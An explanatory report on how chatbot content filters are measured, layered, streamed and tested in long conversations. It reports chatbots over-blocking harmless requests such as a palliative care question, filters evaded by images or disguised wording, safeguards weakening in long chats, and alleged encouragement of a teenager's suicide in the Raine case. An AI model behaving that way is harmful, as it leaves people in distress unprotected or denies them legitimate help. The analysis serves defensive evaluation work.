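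A filter's precision can be much higher in a test than in real use, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful material. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one detector applied to three collections. Its precision averaged about 95% in the two where its target was common, but was 18% in the third, where the target made up 10.5% of the material. The formula relating precision to prevalence had predicted the 18% figure almost exactly.

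The same arithmetic applies to the filters that Broadhurst and colleagues tested. Half of their test conversations were harmful, so the false-positive rate follows from the recall and precision they report. The last two columns show what those rates would mean if 10 of every 100,000 conversations were harmful.

| Filter | Recall | Precision in the test | Implied false-positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked |
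|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 32% | 95% | 1.7% | 3.2 | about 1,700 |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 98% | 1.0% | 5 | about 1,000 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 93% | 82% | 20% | 9.3 | about 20,000 |
| Lattice | 93% | 90% | 10% | 9.3 | about 10,000 |

False-positive rates would probably be lower in real use, because ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, tend to be easier to tell from harmful ones than the harmless conversations in a safety dataset are. Even so, a filter that was right nine times in ten in the test could be wrong nearly every time it blocked something in real use.

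*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends judging a filter at the false-positive rate the company will use, because average accuracy can hide poor recall when that rate is very low. A company that can tolerate blocking 1 harmless answer in 1,000 should ask each supplier for the recall at that rate. It will also need many more than 1,000 harmless test texts, because 1,000 would produce only about one false alarm, too few to measure the rate.

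### Four filters on dangerous medical questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions in ten categories, including deliberate overdose, suicide and covert poisoning. Language models drafted the questions, and people with medical backgrounds removed or rewrote the implausible ones. For comparison, the study also used 1,000 harmless questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each filter received only the question.

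| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked (of 1,100) | Recall | Harmless questions blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 1,085 | 99% | 64 or 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (IBM) | 1,063 | 97% | 38 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 1,044 | 95% | 13 or 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 506 | 46% | 1 or 2 |

The table gives two numbers where the paper's main text and appendix differ. The paper also gives ShieldGemma's recall as 98.5%, which does not match its own count. These discrepancies matter most for ShieldGemma, whose false alarms could be fairly rare or quite common depending on which figure is correct.

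OpenAI's moderation service missed more than half of the dangerous questions, but it might not be the worst choice for a consumer product. If 10 of every 100,000 medical questions were dangerous, it would catch about 5 and block 100 to 200 harmless ones. Llama Guard would catch nearly all 10 and block 6,400 to 7,400 harmless ones. These rates come from exam questions, which are formal and complete, so they may not hold for a frightened person's half-finished message.

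The researchers then placed three of the filters in front of five open models and had another model judge the results. One measure was safe helpfulness, which meant withholding dangerous details while still offering useful guidance, such as whom to call. Without a filter, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 on this measure and gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. Adding Llama Guard reduced unsafe answers to 0.1%, but it also reduced the safe helpfulness score to 1.3.

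The drop occurs because the filter stops the question before the model sees it and returns a standard refusal, which the judge counts as no help. The filter prevented about 17 unsafe answers out of 1,100, but it also replaced nearly all the others with a bare refusal, although the model had handled most of those questions well. A person who asks about lethal doses may be suicidal, and a careful answer can offer a crisis line and a reason to call it.

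A company can avoid much of this loss by writing a separate replacement message for each category. A blocked question about an overdose could show the emergency number, advice not to wait for symptoms and a crisis line. The company should also test whether filtering the model's answers works better than filtering users' questions, since an output filter could let good answers through.

### How harmful answers get through

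Some harmful answers don't fit any filter category. In the Gemini API, the "dangerous" category covers content that promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities. If a chatbot tells a user with black stools to wait until Monday, or gives the wrong date for a court hearing, nothing in the wording fits that description. As with the asthma answers, a lower threshold would not help. The company would have to add a category, with examples labelled by doctors or lawyers, and even that might not be enough.

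Whether a text is harmful can also depend on context. "Two tablets every four hours" may be right for an adult but dangerous for the toddler the user mentioned three messages earlier. Filters can misjudge a question's purpose too. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama Guard passed several dangerous questions but blocked one about how palliative care teams ease breathing distress in dying patients. About 40% of the dangerous questions used a professional or forensic setting as cover, which the researchers suggest explains much of what OpenAI's service missed. Some harm is spread over so many messages that no single one would justify a block.

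Unfamiliar wording causes misses even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that check actions AI agents are about to take, such as deleting a database. One filter used 174 rules that matched patterns in the text. It missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection its developers had used to patch gaps in the rules, and 52.9% in a collection from areas the rules did not target. A consumer filter could have the same trouble with new slang for a drug, a regional name for a benefit or a language with few training examples.

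Updates may not close such gaps. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the cloud version of Gemini, states that Google does not update the adjustable filter for a model after releasing it. A developer who stays on an older model for its predictable behaviour therefore also keeps the older filter.

The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so severely harmful content can get through if the filter gives it a low probability. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may have a higher probability of being unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe.

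The cloud version scores probability and severity separately, and by default it blocks a text if either score reaches the chosen level. In a sample output that Google publishes, one text has a hate speech probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity of 0.28 (low). At the strictest setting, the default method would block this text for hate speech, but a filter that used probability alone would not.

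Severity should affect the threshold. Let $s$ be the real chance that a text is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of showing a harmful text and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm when $sC_m > (1-s)C_b$, or

$$s > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If showing an insult is as bad as blocking a good answer, the company should block any answer that is at least 50% likely to contain an insult. If showing a lethal dose is 99 times as bad as blocking a good answer, it should block any answer that is at least 1% likely to contain one.

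The formula requires real probabilities, and a filter's raw scores usually aren't real probabilities. Suppose a filter was trained on examples that were half harmful, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. If only 10 in 100,000 live answers are harmful and the texts otherwise resemble the examples, an answer that scores 0.9 has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. The company can correct for this by having people label a sample of live answers at each score level.

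Finally, text-only filters miss harmful requests sent as images. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave two such filters 100 harmful requests as ordinary text, and one blocked all 100 while the other blocked 81. When the same words were sent in pictures, neither filter blocked any of them, or any harmless pictures, because the pictures never reached the filters. A third filter that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form.

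Consumers often send photos of rashes, medicine packets and court letters. A text-only filter would receive only the accompanying message, perhaps "what should I do about this?". A company should list every form of input its chatbot accepts and every form of output it produces, including voice and attached files, and check that a filter receives each one.

### Why two filters may be little better than one

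An obvious response to misses is to add another filter. If each of two filters misses 10% of harmful texts, multiplying the rates suggests that together they miss only 1%. That holds only if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same text:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

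Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the filters' miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 10%, this simplifies to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

| Correlation between misses | Share of harmful texts that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Yang measured how correlated the agent filters' errors were, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Pairing one of these judges with a rule-based filter worked much better. The rule-based filter missed 13.4% on its own, but both filters in this pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

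How well a filter works alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang found that adding rules to the rule-based filter cut its own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human as misses. But the added rules caught nothing that groups of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, yet for each group it caught two or three that the judges had missed.

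These tests involved software agents, and no attacker adapted to the filters, so the exact numbers may not apply to chatbots. Mixing methods also helped less on unfamiliar material, where every filter missed most cases.

Language models make similar mistakes in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share an underlying design. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not reliably identify which one.

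Medical errors show the same pattern. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) combined models in groups of three and found that all three agreed on many of the high-risk errors. A company that asks three models whether some advice is safe should not count their agreement as three independent checks.

Part of the overlap arises because some texts are hard to judge, and many of them will be hard for a different filter too. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges to difficulty, depending on how it was measured. Still, a second filter should work as differently as possible from the first. For questions about medicine, the second filter could be software that compares any dose in the answer with a published maximum. For court claims, it could be a rule that blocks any answer that omits the deadline for responding.

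False alarms mostly add up as a company adds filters. Two independent filters that each block 1% of harmless answers will together block about 2%. The combined rate can also be higher than the separate rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and estimated from each one's results that the full set would refuse 60% of the harmless requests in their test, but it refused 83%. A company therefore has to run all its filters on the same texts and count both the harmful texts that the full set misses and the harmless ones that it blocks.

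### How much the filter adds to the model's own refusals

When a product has both a filter and a safety-trained model, either one can refuse a request. Test reports often attribute all the refusals to the filter, even though the model might have refused many of the same requests without it.

The medical benchmark shows how large the difference can be. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the dangerous questions. If it had blocked questions at random, it would have prevented about 46% of each model's unsafe answers. The table, calculated from Li and colleagues' results, shows the percentage it actually prevented.

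| Model | Unsafe answers without the filter | With the filter | Share of unsafe answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | none |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 45% |

For OpenBioLLM, which answered most of the dangerous questions, the filter prevented close to the expected share of those answers. For the three safest models it prevented almost none, probably because it blocked the plainly worded questions, which those models already refused, and missed the disguised ones that they answered. The filter still cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safe helpfulness by about half, from 96.2 to 50.8.

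Zhang and colleagues counted filter blocks and the model's own refusals separately. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so testers can count those messages exactly. A judge then counts the model's refusals among the remaining replies. The researchers tested one text-only filter with two open models, using 100 requests per condition.

The filter accounted for 0% to 99% of all refusals, depending on what it could read. When the harmful text was in an image, the filter blocked nothing and every refusal came from the model. When the requests were disguised text, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals. When the testers gave the filter the original request without the disguise, it blocked 98 of 100 and accounted for 99% of refusals.

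The last condition could never occur in a live product, where the filter receives only what the user sends. But the researchers found that some testing software stores the original request and the disguised version side by side, which makes it easy to give the filter the wrong one by accident. A buyer who sees a very high block rate should ask exactly what text the filter was given.

A filter that accounts for only a small share of the refusals may still be useful, and the product may be safe because the model itself refuses well. But if the company replaces the model with one that refuses less, or retrains it to be more agreeable, the protection it had credited to the filter may disappear.

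A company can measure a filter's effect by running the same questions with the filter on and off. It should count the unsafe answers the filter prevented and the good answers it removed, and repeat the comparison for every new model.

### Blocking people who need an answer

A filter can catch all harmful content by blocking everything, so a safety score means little without the share of harmless requests the filter refuses. In tests on Gemini models, Zhang and colleagues found that the set-up with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

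An overall false-positive rate can hide how often a filter blocks answers to sensitive questions. Suppose 5% of harmless answers concern overdoses, abuse or self-harm, and a filter blocks 10% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is

$$0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 0.5\% = 0.975\%$$

The company could truthfully report a rate of about 1%, even though one in ten people with a sensitive question got no answer. It should report the rate separately for each subject and measure it using real users' wording. The palliative care question that Llama Guard blocked could easily have come from someone looking after a dying parent.

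Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports that the adjustable filter settings in Google's developer service appeared to stop working after the release of the Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, noticed the problem while working on a platform for victims of sexual violence. Apps that support trauma survivors became unusable because the survivors' own accounts contain the material that the filters look for. A company that builds on another firm's model should therefore rerun its harmless test questions, as well as its harmful ones, whenever the supplier changes the model.

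It is harder to tell how often the Gemini app blocks harmless requests. In July 2026, a Google vice-president asked users on X what the app still did badly and received more than 1,700 replies. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) lists the ten most common requests. Only one concerned a safety restriction, the limit on images of celebrities, which Google is keeping. But people who reply to an executive's post are not a random sample, and a user who was refused help with an abusive partner is unlikely to say so in public.

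False alarms do more damage when they count against the user's account. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that some Gemini users say they received warnings for uploading a photo of themselves or editing photos of their own children. Google has confirmed banning some accounts by mistake, mostly those of developers using outside tools. When real harm is rare, nearly all flagged texts can be harmless, so a company should not penalise anyone on a filter's score alone.

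A milder response can make a false alarm less harmful. The company might set two thresholds and replace the answer only when the filter's score is above the higher one. For scores between the two, it could show the answer with a crisis line or emergency advice beside it. The person asking about a dying parent would then still get an answer, and a suicidal person would still see the number to call.

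## Screening an answer before or while the user reads it

An output filter protects a user only if it flags harmful text before the user reads it. Most chatbots display an answer as the model generates it, so a company has to choose between making users wait and letting them read unchecked text.

### Holding, releasing in pieces or withdrawing

The most cautious option is to hold the whole answer until the filter has scored it. If a model writes 80 tokens a second, an answer of 400 tokens (about 300 words) leaves the user waiting five seconds. The fastest option is to show each word as the model writes it and withdraw the answer if the filter flags it. A compromise is to filter the answer one sentence at a time and show each sentence as soon as it passes.

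*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the delays by replaying test answers. The software split each answer at punctuation marks into pieces of about 10 tokens, and the filter took 36 milliseconds to check each piece. The model writes the next piece while the filter checks the previous one. At 80 tokens a second, the model takes 125 milliseconds to write 10 tokens, so the filter keeps up. The table applies these timings to the 400-token answer.

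| Method | First words appear after | Last words appear after | Can the user see unchecked text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at once, withdraw if flagged | almost no time | 5.0 seconds | yes |
| Release by sentence, model keeps writing | 0.16 seconds | 5.04 seconds | no |
| Release by sentence, model pauses for each check | 0.16 seconds | 6.4 seconds | no |
| Hold the whole answer | 5.04 seconds | 5.04 seconds | no |

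Checking each sentence before releasing it barely delays the user if the filter is fast. A filter that took a full second per check would fall far behind the model.

Suppliers offer both settings, but their defaults differ. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that Amazon's cloud service holds each piece until the scan finishes, unless the developer chooses to send pieces immediately and block only the later ones. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, which covers the company's filtering software, describes the opposite default, in which the user receives each block of 200 tokens before the filter checks it.

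### Judging an unfinished answer

A filter that runs while the chatbot is writing has to judge an unfinished answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that filters built for complete answers are worse at judging partial ones, so they tend to stop harmful answers late. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by training their filter on partial answers too, with extra examples from around the first harmful sentence. On one test set, this raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

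Across five test sets, Yu and colleagues caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. The false-alarm rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15% between test sets, so a company can't assume the average will apply to its own users.

Some filters stop answers too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first harmful token in each of 300 answers. Two existing streaming filters tended to intervene before that token, which suggests they were reacting to keywords. *FreoStream* (2026) also lists the blocking of sensitive but harmless content among the main weaknesses of streaming filters. For example, an answer about a paracetamol overdose may have to describe liver damage before it tells the user to call an ambulance. A filter that reacts to the description would cut the answer off before that instruction.

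A filter can average its score over recent tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't end the answer. In *PGuard* (2026), more than 95% of the answers flagged by such filters kept a high score for at least 20 tokens in a row. Averaging makes the flags steadier but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a filter to predict whether the rest of an answer will turn harmful. During training, a model continued each partial answer in several ways, and the filter learned to predict the average harmfulness of the continuations. It performed slightly better than an existing streaming filter, with an F1 score of 81.9 out of 100 compared with 80.4. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

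### ResponseGuard and the price of stopping early

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested how much harmful text a fast filter called ResponseGuard can keep from users. ResponseGuard scores the user's request, the answer so far and any image together in 68 milliseconds. Na fed it harmful answers one sentence at a time and stopped each answer when the score reached 0.5. This stopped 95.0% of the harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer, or the first 28 tokens of a 400-token answer.

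At the same threshold, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Na chose this threshold to stop harm early and says a live product would accept lower recall to reduce false alarms. If 10 in every 100,000 answers were harmful, at these rates it would stop nine or ten of them and about 28,500 harmless ones. Everyday answers would probably set off fewer false alarms than test answers, but the number could still be far too high for a consumer product.

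Checking an answer after every sentence gives the filter more chances to catch a harmful answer, but also more chances to block a harmless one. If each of 20 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The increase is smaller in practice because each check covers the earlier sentences again, so the checks are not independent. Even so, a threshold that works well on finished answers will usually block more harmless ones when the filter applies it after every sentence. A company should therefore choose the threshold using streamed answers, and count a harmless answer as blocked if the filter flags it at any point.

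Raising ResponseGuard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 weakened it only slightly. It still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers and withheld 87.5% of the harmful text. A much higher threshold would let more harm through, and the company would need another way to handle doubtful answers.

### Passing uncertain answers to a slower check

A fast filter can decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a slower, more careful check. This works only if the filter's scores show when it is likely to be wrong. ResponseGuard's scores do this reasonably well. In Na's test, its error rate was 17.2% across all cases but 5.5% on the half with the most certain scores.

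It follows that ResponseGuard was wrong on about 29% of the half it set aside. A slower check improves the overall result only if it does better than that on the same difficult cases. If it were wrong on 10% of them, the two stages together would have an error rate of

$$0.5 \times 5.5\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 7.75\%$$

Half of all answers is too many to send to a slow check, but a company can send fewer. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) built a two-stage filter for users' questions. The fast first stage settled 123 of 130 test questions and sent the other seven to the second stage. The average check took 42 milliseconds, and the system got 129 of the 130 right. The test was small, and questions may be easier to screen than half-written answers.

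Chen's results also show that the slower second stage has to be trained for the subject it screens. Before extra training, its larger model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions about law and compliance, such as whether a certain kind of online post is a crime. After training on similar questions, it flagged one. A debt or tenancy chatbot would need similar training for its filter, because people in legal trouble often have to name the offence or threat they are asking about.

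The company shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone to choose which answers get the slower check. A politely worded answer with a wrong court deadline will probably get a low risk score with high confidence, so the company should also choose answers by their content, for example any answer that gives a dose, states a legal deadline or tells someone with symptoms to wait.

### Whether a filter should reason before deciding

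The slower check could be a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In Na's comparison, a reasoning filter wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took about 10 seconds, roughly 150 times as long as ResponseGuard. Its F1 score was slightly lower on answers (76.6 against 77.3) but higher on users' questions (78.7 against 75.9), mainly because of questions that included images.

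Those two filters differed in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. An earlier paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), tests that effect more directly. Na trained two versions of the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples. One learned to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Their F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42 respectively, so the reasoning brought no measurable benefit.

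The paper also introduces LeanGuard, a smaller filter that gives only a verdict. It scored 82.9, slightly above a published reasoning filter with three times as many parameters, and used about a hundredth of the computation. The gap was wider when the threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 1%. At that setting, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts, still less than half, while the reasoning filter caught 10.1%. The reasoning filter gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold.

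One explanation is that the reasoning filter's verdict was usually set before it generated any reasoning. When Na had the filter generate new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them.

These results are a good argument against running a reasoning filter on every sentence, but they are less informative about medical or legal answers. Na acknowledges that the standard tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, and expects it to help when a decision takes several steps or requires looking something up. Judging the advice to someone with black stools takes several steps, because the filter has to connect the painkiller, the symptom and the suggested delay. Written reasons also help the person who later reviews a blocked answer.

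### Comparing claims with trusted sources

For sensitive tasks, a second check can compare the answer's factual claims with trusted sources before the user sees the answer. For example, a chatbot might tell someone in England that they have 28 days to respond to a court claim. Software extracts that statement, retrieves the court service's guidance, and uses a model to compare the two. The guidance allows 28 days only to people who first send an acknowledgement, so the check should reject the statement as it stands.

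Checking every sentence would be slow and mostly pointless. *MedFact* (2025), which describes a collection of chatbot answers to 1,500 Chinese medical questions, selected claims by factors such as their likely impact and whether they were current. That left 7,409 claims, about five per answer.

*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) sorts health claims by whether the sources support them, contradict them or don't address them. A company needs a rule for the last group, since those claims may be true. For a dose or a deadline, the sensible rule is to remove the claim and refer the user to someone who can confirm it.

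The comparison can go wrong because the model making it may misread the source or invent a quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for clinical answers. Each claim must have a citation and a quotation, and ordinary software catches invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the source. A model then judges whether the quotation supports the whole claim. This step can still fail, since a genuine quotation about adult doses could appear to support a claim about a child.

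*MedFact* and *Verifiable by Construction* use prepared questions, so neither can show how many wrong answers such a check would stop in a live product. The company has to measure that, along with how many correct answers the check holds back. Even if the check wrongly rejected only 2% of true claims, it would reject at least one claim in nearly 10% of correct answers containing five claims. Asking a second model to check claims from memory also makes little sense, since models often share the same medical errors.

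Claim checking has two larger gaps. It misses omissions, because an answer that never mentions the court deadline contains no false claim about it. It can also miss bad advice, because some of the worst advice isn't a factual claim. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which deals with mental health chatbots, instructs the model that extracts claims to ignore general advice. An extractor with the same instructions could skip "it can probably wait until Monday". The company therefore needs a separate list of what each kind of answer must contain, like the marking guides experts write for tests. For a question about a court claim, the list would include the deadline, and for one about black stools, it would include getting help immediately.

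Some suppliers sell a version of this check. Microsoft's "groundedness" check looks for passages that the source documents do not support and either marks them or blocks the answer. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, it works only with streamed answers and in four regions, two in the US and one each in France and Canada. A developer who wants to hold back the whole answer would therefore have to request a stream and collect it before showing anything. The check also can't detect errors or outdated information in the source documents themselves.

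### What to do after a flag

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions: blocking the text and showing a replacement message, masking personal details, and only recording that the text was flagged. Recording lets developers test a new filter on live answers before it can block any. A consumer chatbot needs more options because the best action depends on what is wrong with the answer.

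| Action | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and show a fixed message | threats and insults | an urgent question goes unanswered |
| Refuse, with a crisis line or emergency advice | suicide, overdose, abuse | a false alarm replaces a more useful answer |
| Add what is missing | an omitted deadline or warning | the user may have stopped reading |
| Rewrite | a false claim in a good answer | a later draft may slip past the filter |
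| Pass to a stronger model | doubtful medical or legal advice | delay, and possibly the same error |
| Pass to a person | immediate danger | nobody is available in time |

Rewriting works well when the first answer was an unlucky draw. It works badly when the model often gets the question wrong, because each new draft is another chance for a bad answer to pass the filter. If the elicitation probability is $p$, the filter's recall is $R$ and it raises no false alarms, redrawing until an answer passes means that the user receives a bad answer with probability

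$$\frac{p(1-R)}{1-pR}$$

If a filter catches 90% of bad answers and the model gets a question wrong half the time, refusing after a flag means the user sees a bad answer 5% of the time. Generating new answers until one passes raises that to 9%. For a question the model gets wrong once in 1,000 tries, the two approaches give almost the same result. A reasonable policy is to tell the model what was wrong, allow one rewrite, check it, and refuse while offering help if that fails too.

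Handing conversations over to a person is expensive for a large chatbot. One that gives 40 million answers a day and passes on one in 10,000 would create 4,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, these would take more than 40 people a full working day. Someone who has taken an overdose can't wait in that queue, so the emergency number has to appear on the screen immediately.

### Late harm, text already read and filters that time out

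A filter with a short input limit can easily miss harm near the end of a long answer. LeanGuard accepts at most 512 tokens, including the user's message. After a 200-token message, it would not check the end of a 400-token answer. Na found that 512 tokens were enough on public tests, but most of those texts are short or contain the harm near the start. Consumer answers, by contrast, often end with the dose or with advice on when to see a doctor.

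NVIDIA's software splits a long answer into blocks and checks each block together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one. A dose in the third block might look harmless because the filter no longer has the sentence in the first block saying that the patient is a toddler. Testers can measure such misses by placing the same harmful sentence at the beginning, middle and end of long answers and comparing the filter's recall.

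Stopping an answer partway can be dangerous. If the filter passes "take two tablets now" and then blocks the next piece, the user may never see "unless you have had some in the last four hours". Microsoft warns developers that a stopped answer may be incomplete and leaves them to decide what to do with it. On medical questions, the app should remove the partial answer and show a complete replacement.

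An app can delete harmful text from the screen, but the user may have read it by then. Under NVIDIA's default, a user may have received up to 200 tokens of a harmful block when the filter rejects it. The software then sends an error, and the text may remain visible unless the app deletes it. People read about four words a second, so deleting the block within half a second prevents them from reading most of it, though they could still read a phrase as short as "Please die." A voice assistant can't retract what it has already said.

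The filter may also fail to run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered with an error marker in the accompanying data. A developer whose software ignores the marker won't know the answer wasn't filtered. For a chatbot that gives 40 million answers a day, an hour's outage would release about 1.7 million unfiltered answers, including about 170 harmful ones if 10 in every 100,000 are harmful.

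Blocking every answer during a filter outage would shut down the whole chatbot, which could also hurt people who need help. The company can instead set the rule by subject, so that recipes go out unchecked while questions about medicines, self-harm or court claims get a fixed message with the relevant phone number. This requires a way to recognise the subject that doesn't depend on the failed filter. Engineers should count the error markers, set an alarm for when the count rises, and switch the filter off in a test copy of the product to see what users would receive.

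## Testing long conversations with people in distress

Most filters and tests check one answer at a time. A person in distress may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot, and the harm can come from the replies taken together. Testers have to run full conversations and assess each one as a whole to find this harm.

### Replies that pass one by one

The table shows four moments from an invented conversation in which a man who owes £9,000 starts by asking a chatbot for help with a budget.

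| Message | What he writes | What the chatbot replies | Verdict on the reply alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | He has not told his wife about the debt | It is understandable to want privacy | pass |
| 15 | Only the chatbot doesn't judge him | He can come back and talk at any time | pass |
| 30 | Everyone would be better off without him | He sounds worn out, and a lower monthly payment might help | doubtful |
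| 38 | He has put his papers in order and feels calm | It is good that he feels better | pass |

A reviewer who read only the last exchange would probably approve it. But clinicians treat sudden calm after hopelessness and putting one's affairs in order as possible warning signs of suicide. The chatbot should have asked him directly whether he was thinking of killing himself, and given him a crisis line number. Its earlier replies had also made it a little easier for him to keep things from his wife.

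Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, describe a similar problem with users who deliberately seek harmful help. Each message can look innocuous, and a late request may be dangerous only because of earlier ones. The man with the debt isn't seeking harmful help, so the signs to look for are different, but a filter that scores his messages separately will also miss danger that shows only across several messages.

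Longer conversations also carry more risk because the model has more chances to fail, and each reply may be riskier than the one before. If replies fail independently and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation of 100 replies has about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one. If the risk instead climbs evenly from 1 in 1,000 at the first reply to 1 in 100 at the hundredth, the chance is about 42%. Testing only first replies would not reveal this difference, because the risk at the first reply is the same in both cases.

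### OpenAI's statements and crisis figures

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company also told reporters that month that conversations can begin harmlessly and "shift into more sensitive territory", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*.

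Two outside groups, Common Sense Media, a US charity that reviews technology for families, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Their report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), said that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations resembling teenagers' real use, as quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*.

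OpenAI's post did not say how much the safeguards weaken or after how many messages. They probably weaken partly because each new token depends on the whole conversation. Hours of warm agreement make further agreement more likely, while the system instructions become a smaller share of the text. If a conversation exceeds the maximum length, the software may also drop the earliest messages, which could include the first mention of suicide.

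In October 2025, when OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users, it estimated how many of them show signs of crisis in a given week.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

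These are signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI also warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures a lot. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). If the share with signs of suicidal planning has stayed the same, that is now at least 1.5 million people a week.

OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave the intended kind of reply 91% of the time in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company put its latest models' reliability at over 95% in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The meaning for a user depends on whether that figure is a share of replies or of conversations. If 5% of replies fail, a conversation with 40 replies contains two bad ones on average.

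In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give fewer harmful mental health answers. The forecast says little about long conversations because it relied on replay, which generates only one new answer per conversation. Replay can show how a new model responds to a long conversation shaped by another model, but not how the conversation would develop over the next hour if the new model kept replying.

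### Raine v. OpenAI and the states' lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over several months it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened. If that is right, the filter worked on single messages, and the failure was the lack of any response to the number of flags.

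In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, including the ban on bypassing its protections.

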